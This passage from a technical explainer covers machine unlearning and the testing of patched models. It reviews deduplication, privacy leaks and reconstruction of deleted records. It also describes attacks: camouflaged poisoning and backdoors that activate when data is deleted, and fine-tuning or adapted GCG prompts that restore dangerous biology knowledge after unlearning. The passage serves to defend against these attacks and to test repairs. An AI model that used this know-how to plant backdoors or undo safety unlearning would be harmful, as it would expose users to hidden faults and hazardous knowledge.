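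Kandpal and colleagues also tested two of the models that Lee and colleagues trained. They generated a million texts from each and counted the different 400-character strings that came from the training data. The number fell from 1,427,212 to 68,090, a factor of about 21. This confirms the earlier finding with another measure but is not an independent replication, because the models were the same.

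Deduplication did less to stop attackers from telling which of a model's outputs are real training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested three methods of doing this, scored so that 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors. One method's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 and another's from 0.86 to 0.68. The third method, which compares the model with another language model, fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. The deduplicated model leaked far fewer passages, but an attacker could still recognise many of those it did leak.

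Deduplication is an unusual patch because it works when α is zero. It also does little harm to quality, since models trained on deduplicated text predicted new text about as well as models trained on the original text, and sometimes better. These results come from models trained from scratch, so a developer with a model already in service gets the benefit only after retraining. Lee and colleagues also warn that deduplication is not enough to protect passwords and medical records, which should not be in training data at all. Deduplication normally leaves one copy, which a model can memorise, so a developer who knows that a document is private has to delete every copy.

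### Near-copies

Finding every copy of the data is difficult. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether altered copies of a passage help a model memorise the original. They continued training four models of one to three billion parameters on data that included artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them. They measured how easily a membership inference attack could detect the originals, and how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

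A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. A copy that kept all its tokens but had one random token inserted after every 20 contributed 0.83 times as much. Replacing words with others that preserved the meaning had nearly the same effect as replacing them at random, so the models seem to have memorised overlapping words more than shared meaning.

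Exact deduplication can miss slightly altered copies. If somebody changes every tenth token of a 100-token passage, no run of more than nine tokens matches the original, so software that looks for matching runs of 50 tokens misses the copy. Near-duplicate matching can catch it if the two documents are similar as a whole, but not if someone has quoted the passage inside an otherwise different document.

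Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a training dataset already deduplicated by document. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies that differed by about a tenth and more than 20,000 that differed by about half. If each of the 3,000 closest counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, together they equal about 1,800 exact copies. This is a rough extrapolation, because the experiments used far fewer copies, but it suggests that deleting only the exact copies could leave most of the problem in place.

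A person who asks a company to delete their letter can identify the letter, so α seems to be 1. But if other documents in the dataset quote it with small changes, the true α is lower, and even perfect retraining without the original may produce a model that can reproduce much of it. Triantafillou and colleagues class the deletion of user data as untraining, which removes only the effect of the flagged samples. That is enough if the person only wants the record removed, but not if they want the model to stop revealing its contents.

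### The privacy onion effect

*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) found that when a developer deletes the most exposed training samples and retrains the model, many of the remaining samples become easier to detect than before.

They measured exposure with a membership inference attack on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained 200,000 small networks, each on a random half or so of the 50,000 training images. Each network took 16 seconds on one graphics processor.
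2. For each image, they compared networks that had trained on it with networks that had not. They looked at the gap between the network's two highest class scores, which tends to differ between the two groups.
3. They used this difference to guess whether a given network had trained on the image. The share of correct guesses was the image's exposure.
4. They deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, many of them atypical or mislabelled, and trained a new set of networks on the other 45,000.
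5. They repeated the attack.

They set the attack to be cautious, so that it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 images that a network had not trained on. At that setting, it identified the following shares of the images that the networks had trained on:

| Images attacked | Share identified |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before the deletion | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed images, before the deletion | 0.1% |
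| The same 45,000, after deletion and retraining | 0.6% |

The deletion helped over the whole dataset, lowering the rate from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, but the rate rose sixfold for the images that remained. If each image were a person's record, the people who had not asked for deletion would be worse off.

Feldman's score shows how this can happen. Suppose a dataset contains two hairless cats, A and B. If 95 percent of models trained on both label B correctly, and 80 percent of models trained on A but not B do, then B's score is the difference, 0.15. The developer then deletes A. If 94 percent of models trained on B still label it correctly, but only 30 percent of models trained on neither cat do, B's score rises to 0.64 and crosses the threshold, even though B itself hasn't changed.

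Carlini and colleagues checked several other explanations. Measurement noise was not responsible, because 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same in two separate sets of 100,000 networks. The smaller dataset was not responsible either, since deleting 5,000 random images left the attack about as effective as before. To test whether deleting unusual images frees up room in the network to memorise others, the researchers replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100. These were extreme outliers, but they did not protect the remaining images.

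The protection seems to come from a few similar images. Carlini and colleagues took ten images whose exposure had risen sharply and scored the attack on them from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1. Deleting all 5,000 images raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting just the 25 most influential images for each of the ten produced more than half of that increase. They point out that an attacker could exploit this by requesting deletions that make a chosen person's record easier to detect.

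It is uncertain how often this would happen with ordinary deletion requests. If the people who request deletion are a random sample, the result for random deletions suggests little harm to the others. But Carlini and colleagues think that people who learn they are at high risk may be the most likely to ask, and that case would be closer to the main experiment. The attack reveals only whether an image was in the training data. That can be sensitive, for instance if the dataset contains only patients with one disease, but it is a smaller leak than reproducing the record.

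The effect also makes privacy tests weaker evidence of deletion. If an attack fails on someone's record, a developer might decide that the record doesn't need to be removed, but the same attack might succeed after other people's data is removed. The training log of a run that excluded the record is therefore better evidence than a passed test.

### Email addresses in language models

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, looked for the same effect in text that a model reproduces. They inserted real email addresses from the published Enron emails into Wikipedia articles, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the edited articles. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short passages from web pages and recorded every training-set address that appeared in its output.

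They then deleted those addresses, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, and repeated the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did. The prompts stopped producing addresses after four rounds of deletion and fine-tuning, though different prompts might still have produced some. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, unlike the random deletions in the image experiment.

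Two fine-tuning runs can differ even with identical data and settings, because the arithmetic on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable. Borkar and colleagues therefore fine-tuned five more models without deleting anything. In all five comparisons, the models fine-tuned after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses than the models fine-tuned without one.

The first model had already assigned the newly exposed addresses a higher probability than addresses that never appeared. A developer could use this to predict which addresses would be exposed next and delete them in the same round. That would save some retraining, but it may not make the remaining data any safer. In the image experiment, deleting 100 images at a time in 50 rounds worked no better than deleting 5,000 at once.

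Adding data can also expose people. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10 to 100 percent. When each token was chosen at random from the few most likely, the model fine-tuned on half the addresses revealed 57, and the model fine-tuned on all of them revealed 283. The new addresses accounted for only part of the increase. Addresses from the first tenth, which were in every model's training data, appeared more than seven times as often in the output of the model fine-tuned on all the addresses as in that of the model fine-tuned on the first tenth alone.

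Further training on other text can make a model reveal an address that it did not reveal before. For example, training on one John's address can make another John's easier to extract. In one experiment, Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that came out only after further training. For each one, they went back to the checkpoint before it appeared, removed text containing the same names from the next part of the training data, and trained again. All but 10 of the addresses stayed hidden.

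Repairs that add counterexamples or attack examples can create a privacy risk, because those examples often contain names, emails and account details. Invented details are better than real ones, but common invented names might still lead the model to output a real address from earlier training. A developer should therefore repeat the extraction test after every round of fine-tuning and include data from earlier stages of training in the test.

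### Keeping the data in order to remove it

Most unlearning methods need the flagged samples, so the developer has to keep private data in order to remove its influence. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, divide the danger into two parts:

total risk at time t = dataset risk at time t + model risk at time t

Storing data creates dataset risk, because an intruder might steal it, and training on the data creates model risk. Both risks accumulate while the data remains in storage and its influence remains in the model. Because each update is expensive, companies often collect deletion requests and process them together. If someone asks for deletion on 1 March and the company updates its model on 1 June, that person is exposed to both risks for three months.

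Newatia and colleagues propose a method called Reload that lets the developer delete the data immediately. It relies on the fact that the gradient of a total loss is the sum of the gradients for its parts:

1. At the end of the original training, the developer saves the gradient of the loss on the whole dataset.
2. When a deletion request arrives, they delete the records at once.
3. They compute the gradient on the remaining data and subtract it from the saved one. The difference is the gradient on the deleted records. If the saved value for one weight is 0.05 and the remaining data gives −0.01, the deleted records must account for 0.06.
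4. They take one step of gradient ascent in that direction.
5. They reset the weights that seem most specific to the deleted records, and fine-tune the model on the remaining data.

In its last step, Reload resets the weights whose gradient on the deleted records is smallest relative to the full gradient. The reasoning is that training has already fitted those weights closely to the deleted records, so little gradient is left. SSD does roughly the opposite and shrinks the weights with high ratios. The two methods' ratios are not identical, but the contrast suggests researchers have not settled how to find the weights responsible for the deleted records' influence.

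Newatia and colleagues report that Reload removed information about chosen entities from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model in under eight minutes. It changed less than 7 percent of the weights and used less than 0.025 percent of the remaining data. They also report that Reload can repair a model when the developer has identified only 10 percent of the corrupted samples.

The saved gradient is derived from private data. Newatia and colleagues argue that reconstructing records from it is difficult in practice, partly because an attacker would not know how many samples contributed to it, but they do not prove that reconstruction is impossible. Reconstruction may be easiest when the developer deletes a single record, because the subtraction then gives the gradient for that record alone.

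The Reload paper interprets the right to be forgotten in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as covering trained models as well as databases. It argues that the law lets a company keep the data temporarily to unlearn it, and that methods like Reload could justify stricter deadlines. This is an interpretation by machine-learning researchers, not a ruling by a data protection authority. Reload is also an approximate method, so retraining would be safer for a company that had to prove complete removal.

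### Copies of the dataset and models already trained on it

When a published dataset contains unlawful material, as LAION-5B did, the publisher can withdraw the dataset and release a clean version, but this does not change the copies other people have already downloaded. If the dataset consists of links to images, users may also have downloaded the images before the withdrawal. Each organisation that holds such copies has to delete the material separately.

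Telling holders of the old version what to delete can also help people find the removed material. Anyone who has both versions of a list of links can compare them to see which links the publisher removed. If those links led to child sexual abuse material, the difference would serve as a directory. Circulating hashes of the removed entries is safer, because holders of the old version can find matches without the publisher giving the links to people who don't already have them. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes similar attacks on models, which identify deleted data from differences between the old and new models' outputs.

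Removing unlawful images from a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Testing whether those models reproduce training images is useful but covers only part of the harm, because an image generator that never copies an abusive photograph might still be able to make new abusive images. To prevent this, the developer has to make the model unlearn the behaviour. Even full retraining without the flagged images may not be enough, because unidentified images may remain in the dataset and the model may be able to combine things it learned from separate lawful pictures. In that case, the developer also has to restrict what the model can generate, or withdraw it.

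## Testing a patched model and attacks on the patch

A developer has to test every repair before the model goes back into service. Even full retraining needs testing, since experiments by Schoepf and colleagues showed that poisoned data the developer missed can bring a backdoor back. Rerunning the original attack is not enough, because a patch can hide a fault without removing it. Some attacks also depend on the patch itself. The attacker either prepares data that does its damage when the developer deletes something, or the attacker compares the model before and after a deletion.

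### A test sequence

1. Reproduce the incident. Testers run the original inputs on the old model to confirm that they set off the fault, then on the patched model with the same settings.
2. Try variants. They change the wording, language, format or position of the attack.
3. Search for the behaviour without the known trigger. For a classifier, they can use a method such as Neural Cleanse. For a language model, they need automated attack programs and people who adapt their attacks to the patch.
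4. Look for side effects. They repeat the ordinary performance tests and check for wrongful refusals, leaks of private data, and errors on harmless inputs that resemble the attack.

A test that repeats the original attack needs enough attempts to distinguish a working patch from chance. If the attack succeeded 5 percent of the time before the patch, 20 attempts have a 36 percent chance of all failing even if the patch did nothing.

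Variants matter because a repair may work only on the form of the data that the developer used to make it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) mentions a method for making a language model forget the Harry Potter books. Other researchers later recovered some of the information, in one case just by changing the format of the questions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that, ideally, the unwanted behaviour should remain absent in foreign languages, under deliberate attempts to extract it, and after a small amount of fine-tuning. It adds that unlearning methods often fail to achieve this.

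### What a clean result means

If a patched model fails a certain kind of test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
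| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A patched model that passes all 300 tests could still have a failure rate of nearly 1 percent. A single failure in 300 raises this upper bound to about 1.6 percent.

A low failure rate may still be too high when attackers can keep trying. A model that fails on average once in 200 attempts has a 22 percent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure, but an attacker who tries 500 times has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

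The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a program writes 300 prompts from ten templates, and the patch works on either every prompt from a template or none. The testers then have only ten independent tests, and the upper bound is 26 percent. Running one prompt 300 times gives a bound for that prompt only.

The bound applies only to the kind of attack that the testers tried. If an attacker planted two triggers and the developer knows only one, testing the known trigger gives no information about the other, however many tests the developer runs. Testing random inputs hardly helps. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs, so if the unknown trigger is one particular pair, 300 random pairs have a 0.0003 percent chance of including it.

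### Removing a fault or hiding it

A patched model can stop showing a behaviour that its weights still encode. To check for this, testers fine-tune a copy of the model on a few examples unrelated to the behaviour, then run the attack again. These examples cannot teach the model a specific fact or a link between a trigger and a command, so if the behaviour returns, the patch had only hidden it.

As a control, testers apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the fault. If the attack success rate rises to 60 percent in the patched copy but only 2 percent in the control, the patch probably hid the fault. If it rises to 60 percent in both, the models learned the behaviour from the fine-tuning data.

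*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests whether unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open language model. It compares three methods. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when a prompt concerns the unwanted topic. NPO is related to gradient ascent and left paraphrases intact in the experiments Triantafillou and colleagues describe. DPO is ordinary safety training, used here to teach the model to refuse.

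The main test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, with four options each, so guessing would score 25 percent. Łucki and colleagues took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused to answer in conversation. They then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from the material that unlearning should preserve.

| Method | Dangerous biology, after the method | Dangerous biology, after ten more examples | General knowledge, after the method |
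|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

Ten examples restored 92 percent of the accuracy that RMU had removed and 66 percent of the accuracy that NPO had removed. A thousand examples restored all of the lost accuracy for every method.

Łucki and colleagues call the examples unrelated, which is a slight overstatement. The examples did not overlap with the dangerous material, but they came from a set that includes general biology. This objection matters little for RMU, because the researchers also restored accuracy to 64.7 percent without further training. They did this by cancelling certain directions in the model's internal activity as it ran, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

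RMU had passed other tests. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers directly from the model's internal activity, they got only 31.8 percent right. Earlier researchers had found that GCG, a program that searches for text to break a model's safeguards, did not work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG and found text that raised accuracy to 53.9 percent when placed before the questions. They think RMU's noise had interfered with the standard search. Failing to find the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it is gone, unless the testers have adapted their search to the repair.

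The general-knowledge scores can also miss damage in the repaired field, because they average over many subjects. RMU lowered the score by only one point, but it makes the model produce gibberish whenever it detects a hazardous topic. Testers therefore need harmless questions from the same field.

These attacks on RMU require access to the model's weights. Hiding a behaviour well may therefore be enough for a hosted chatbot, unless the provider lets customers fine-tune the model, but it is not enough for a model that anyone can download.

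### A fine-tuning test with held-out facts

If testers fine-tune on the topic the developer tried to remove, they may simply teach it again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by dividing the removed facts into two sets, T and V. They choose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events:

1. The developer applies the unlearning method to all the facts.
2. The testers fine-tune the model on T.
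3. They test it on V.

Knowing when Pac-Man came out does not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If training a model on the first date after unlearning brings back the second, the second was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger consider a fact completely removed if the weights after unlearning would have been the same had the fact been different, apart from random variation in training. For example, the weights should not depend on whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, as it was, or in 1949.

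They measure the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

They tested three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: RMU, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on material to be kept, and training on wrong answers. For each test, they trained on 628 facts and held out 157. The unlearning used plain sentences and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by blocking only one format.

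For three sets of facts that Llama had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. Training on T still recovered the dates even when RMU was strong enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge.

The fourth set consisted of invented people with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning. In the original version of their paper, they recovered these facts too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some people appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they corrected the dataset and repeated the experiment, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU.

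If the original model answers nearly every question correctly, a model that has forgotten every birthday would still score about 25 percent by guessing. A rate of 35 percent is only about 10 points above that, so two of the methods seem to have removed most of the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Another possibility is that random birthdays are easy to remove because nothing else the model knows depends on them. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, so their results can't show which explanation is right. The first explanation would fit the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which clean training weakened a backdoor from fine-tuning faster than one from pretraining. A developer who rehearses by planting a fault through fine-tuning and then removing it may expect too much of the same method when the fault comes from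 pretraining.

To check that the test can detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 percent, and training on T brought it back to 83 percent.

The test can still miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network, because revealing some might not reveal the rest. Testers also have to try several step sizes, which takes more compute, because one method designed to resist fine-tuning held up at some step sizes and failed at others. The test does not suit general skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the others.

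To test a patch for a backdoor, a developer can fine-tune a copy of the patched model on clean data and then try the known trigger again. This is worth doing because one of the backdoors from Hu and colleagues' agent became much stronger after clean fine-tuning. The Gaussian-noise audit can separately check for traces of deleted data, but only if the developer added the noise before training.

### Poison that other samples conceal

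A developer who deletes training data on request gives outsiders some control over the model. Liu, Ye and colleagues point out in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) that the same person may contribute training data, request its deletion and use the finished model. An attacker can combine these roles.

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that combines correctly labeled poison samples with camouflage samples that mask the poison's effect. A model trained on both behaves almost normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage, and once the developer does, the model misclassifies a particular image that the attacker has chosen. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet.

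Better unlearning does not help. Removing the camouflage as requested leaves the poison in the training data, so even full retraining on the remaining data would produce a poisoned model.

*ReVeil* (2025) applies the same idea to backdoors. The attacker prepares both kinds of sample without access to the developer's model and needs only an ordinary user's right to request deletion. The developer may test the model for poisoning before release and find nothing, because the backdoor hardly works at that point.

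One defence is to repeat the tests after every deletion, but this requires a lot of testing if deletion requests arrive daily. Handling them in monthly batches would reduce the testing, but people's data would stay in the model for longer. The tests may also miss a trigger that only the attacker knows.

If someone withdraws half of their samples, the developer could also leave out the other half at the next training run. This would remove the poison even if nobody recognised it, but it would also discard good data from honest contributors. An attacker could evade this by submitting the poison and the camouflage from separate accounts.

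Developers could cause the same problem by accident, because counterexamples that suppress a backdoor work much like camouflage. If a later clean-up removes them but misses some of the poison, the backdoor may return when the developer retrains on the remaining data. The provenance record should therefore show which samples belong to an earlier repair.

### Malicious deletion requests

Deletion can do harm even when there is no hidden poison. Liu, Ye and colleagues describe deletion requests designed to make a model lose more than it should. This could happen if the developer runs an unlearning method on whatever file the user submits. Gradient ascent, for example, changes the weights to increase the loss on the samples it receives, whether or not the model ever trained on them.

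The survey recommends checking that the data in an unlearning request was in the training set. A developer can compare hashes and then use their own stored copy for the unlearning. This requires keeping the copy or at least its hash, and an honest request may fail the check if the developer resized a photograph before training. Full retraining avoids the problem of false requests, because deleting a sample that isn't in the dataset changes nothing.

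The check does not stop someone from submitting harmful requests about data they did contribute. Screening for poisoned data may not help either. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) presents an attack on unlearning that uses informative but benign-looking samples. On CIFAR-10, none of the passive poison detectors in its tests identified them.

The developer can also monitor the model during unlearning and stop the process if accuracy drops sharply. They then need another way to delete the data, since a person's right to have their data removed presumably does not depend on how the model performs afterwards. Retraining is the obvious fallback, but attackers can also exploit its cost.

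### Raising the cost of unlearning

For simple models, some methods can guarantee that unlearning gives nearly the same result as retraining. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, studied one that works like this:

1. When a deletion request arrives, the software estimates how the weights would change without the sample, using influence functions, and makes that change.
2. It calculates an upper limit on the error of this estimate and adds it to a running total.
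3. If the total exceeds a fixed threshold, the guarantee no longer holds, so the software retrains the model from the start and resets the total to zero.

An earlier study found that full retraining took about 1,000 times as long as a quick update, so the method saves a lot of work as long as the total grows slowly. Marchant and colleagues showed that an attacker can contribute slightly altered samples that make the total grow much faster when the developer deletes them.

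The experiments used logistic regression. On images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, the software normally handled about 132 deletions before it had to retrain, but only about eight under attack. If retraining takes as long as 1,000 quick updates, the average time per deletion rises about 13-fold. Across four datasets, the number of deletions between retraining runs fell by 67 to 94 percent. The models' accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the attack. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had similar data but could not see the developer's training set.

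A developer can make the model less sensitive to individual samples by adding more noise and limiting the size of the weights more strictly. With the strictest setting that Marchant and colleagues tried on the two digits, the software handled 512 deletions under attack, compared with 132 without an attack at the milder setting. But accuracy without an attack fell from 95.4 to 92.6 percent.

Another defence is to reject training samples that have an unusually large influence on the model. This would also reject some legitimate samples, which Feldman's work on rare cases suggests are often the most useful for training. A developer could also choose a method that never retrains, which keeps the running time constant but may leave some of the removed data's influence in place.

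The attack works against only a narrow set of systems. When Marchant and colleagues wrote their paper, there was no practical method with this kind of guarantee for deep networks, and a developer who retrains on a fixed schedule has no threshold for the attacker to exceed. A company that retrains whenever enough requests arrive could still face a similar problem if someone sends many of them.

### Recovering a deleted record from two versions of a model

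Publishing a model before and after a deletion can reveal what the developer deleted. The same thing happens with simple averages. Suppose a company reports that its 100 employees earn $40,000 on average. One person asks for their record to be removed, and the average for the other 99 is $39,800. Anyone can then calculate the missing salary:

100 × 40,000 − 99 × 39,800 = $59,800

Neither average reveals it alone.

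Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show that linear regression has the same weakness. This model multiplies each feature of a record, such as age or working hours, by a weight and adds up the results. When the developer deletes one record and retrains,

C × (old weights − new weights) = a × x

where x is the list of features in the deleted record, a is a single number, and C is a table describing how the features vary together in the training data. The left side is therefore a multiple of the deleted record. An attacker cannot see C but can estimate it from public data of the same kind.

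For other models the relationship is approximate. Investigators use influence functions to estimate how a sample would change the weights, and this attacker reverses the formula to estimate the sample from the change in the weights.

Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on US census survey data from three states. They reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly with linear regression. The reconstructions were less exact with logistic regression and another simple classifier, but many were still very close. They also recovered recognisable pictures from simple image classifiers, including some trained on CIFAR-10.

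In every case the developer had retrained from scratch, so incomplete unlearning did not cause the leak. A standard membership inference attack on a single linear model did little better than guessing, so the people in the dataset were fairly safe until one of them asked to have their data deleted.

The attacker needs the full weights of both versions of the model. The experiments covered the deletion of one record at a time and did not include deep networks trained from start to finish. But the method also applies when a developer retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network, which is a common way to build a classifier with little computation.

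Attackers without the weights can still compare the outputs of the original and patched models. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* reports that this can identify deleted records even with SISA, an exact unlearning method that retrains the affected models. Returning only the predicted class, without its probability, would give an attacker less to compare, but some customers need the probabilities.

Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, though it can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in the experiment on photographed house numbers. Deleting several records in the same update should also make each one harder to separate from the others, but everyone who requested a deletion would wait longer.

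It also helps to keep the old version private. Testers need it to compare the model before and after the patch, but they can use a restricted-access copy and destroy it afterward, unless investigators still need it as evidence. If the developer has already published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can compare the old version with the new one.
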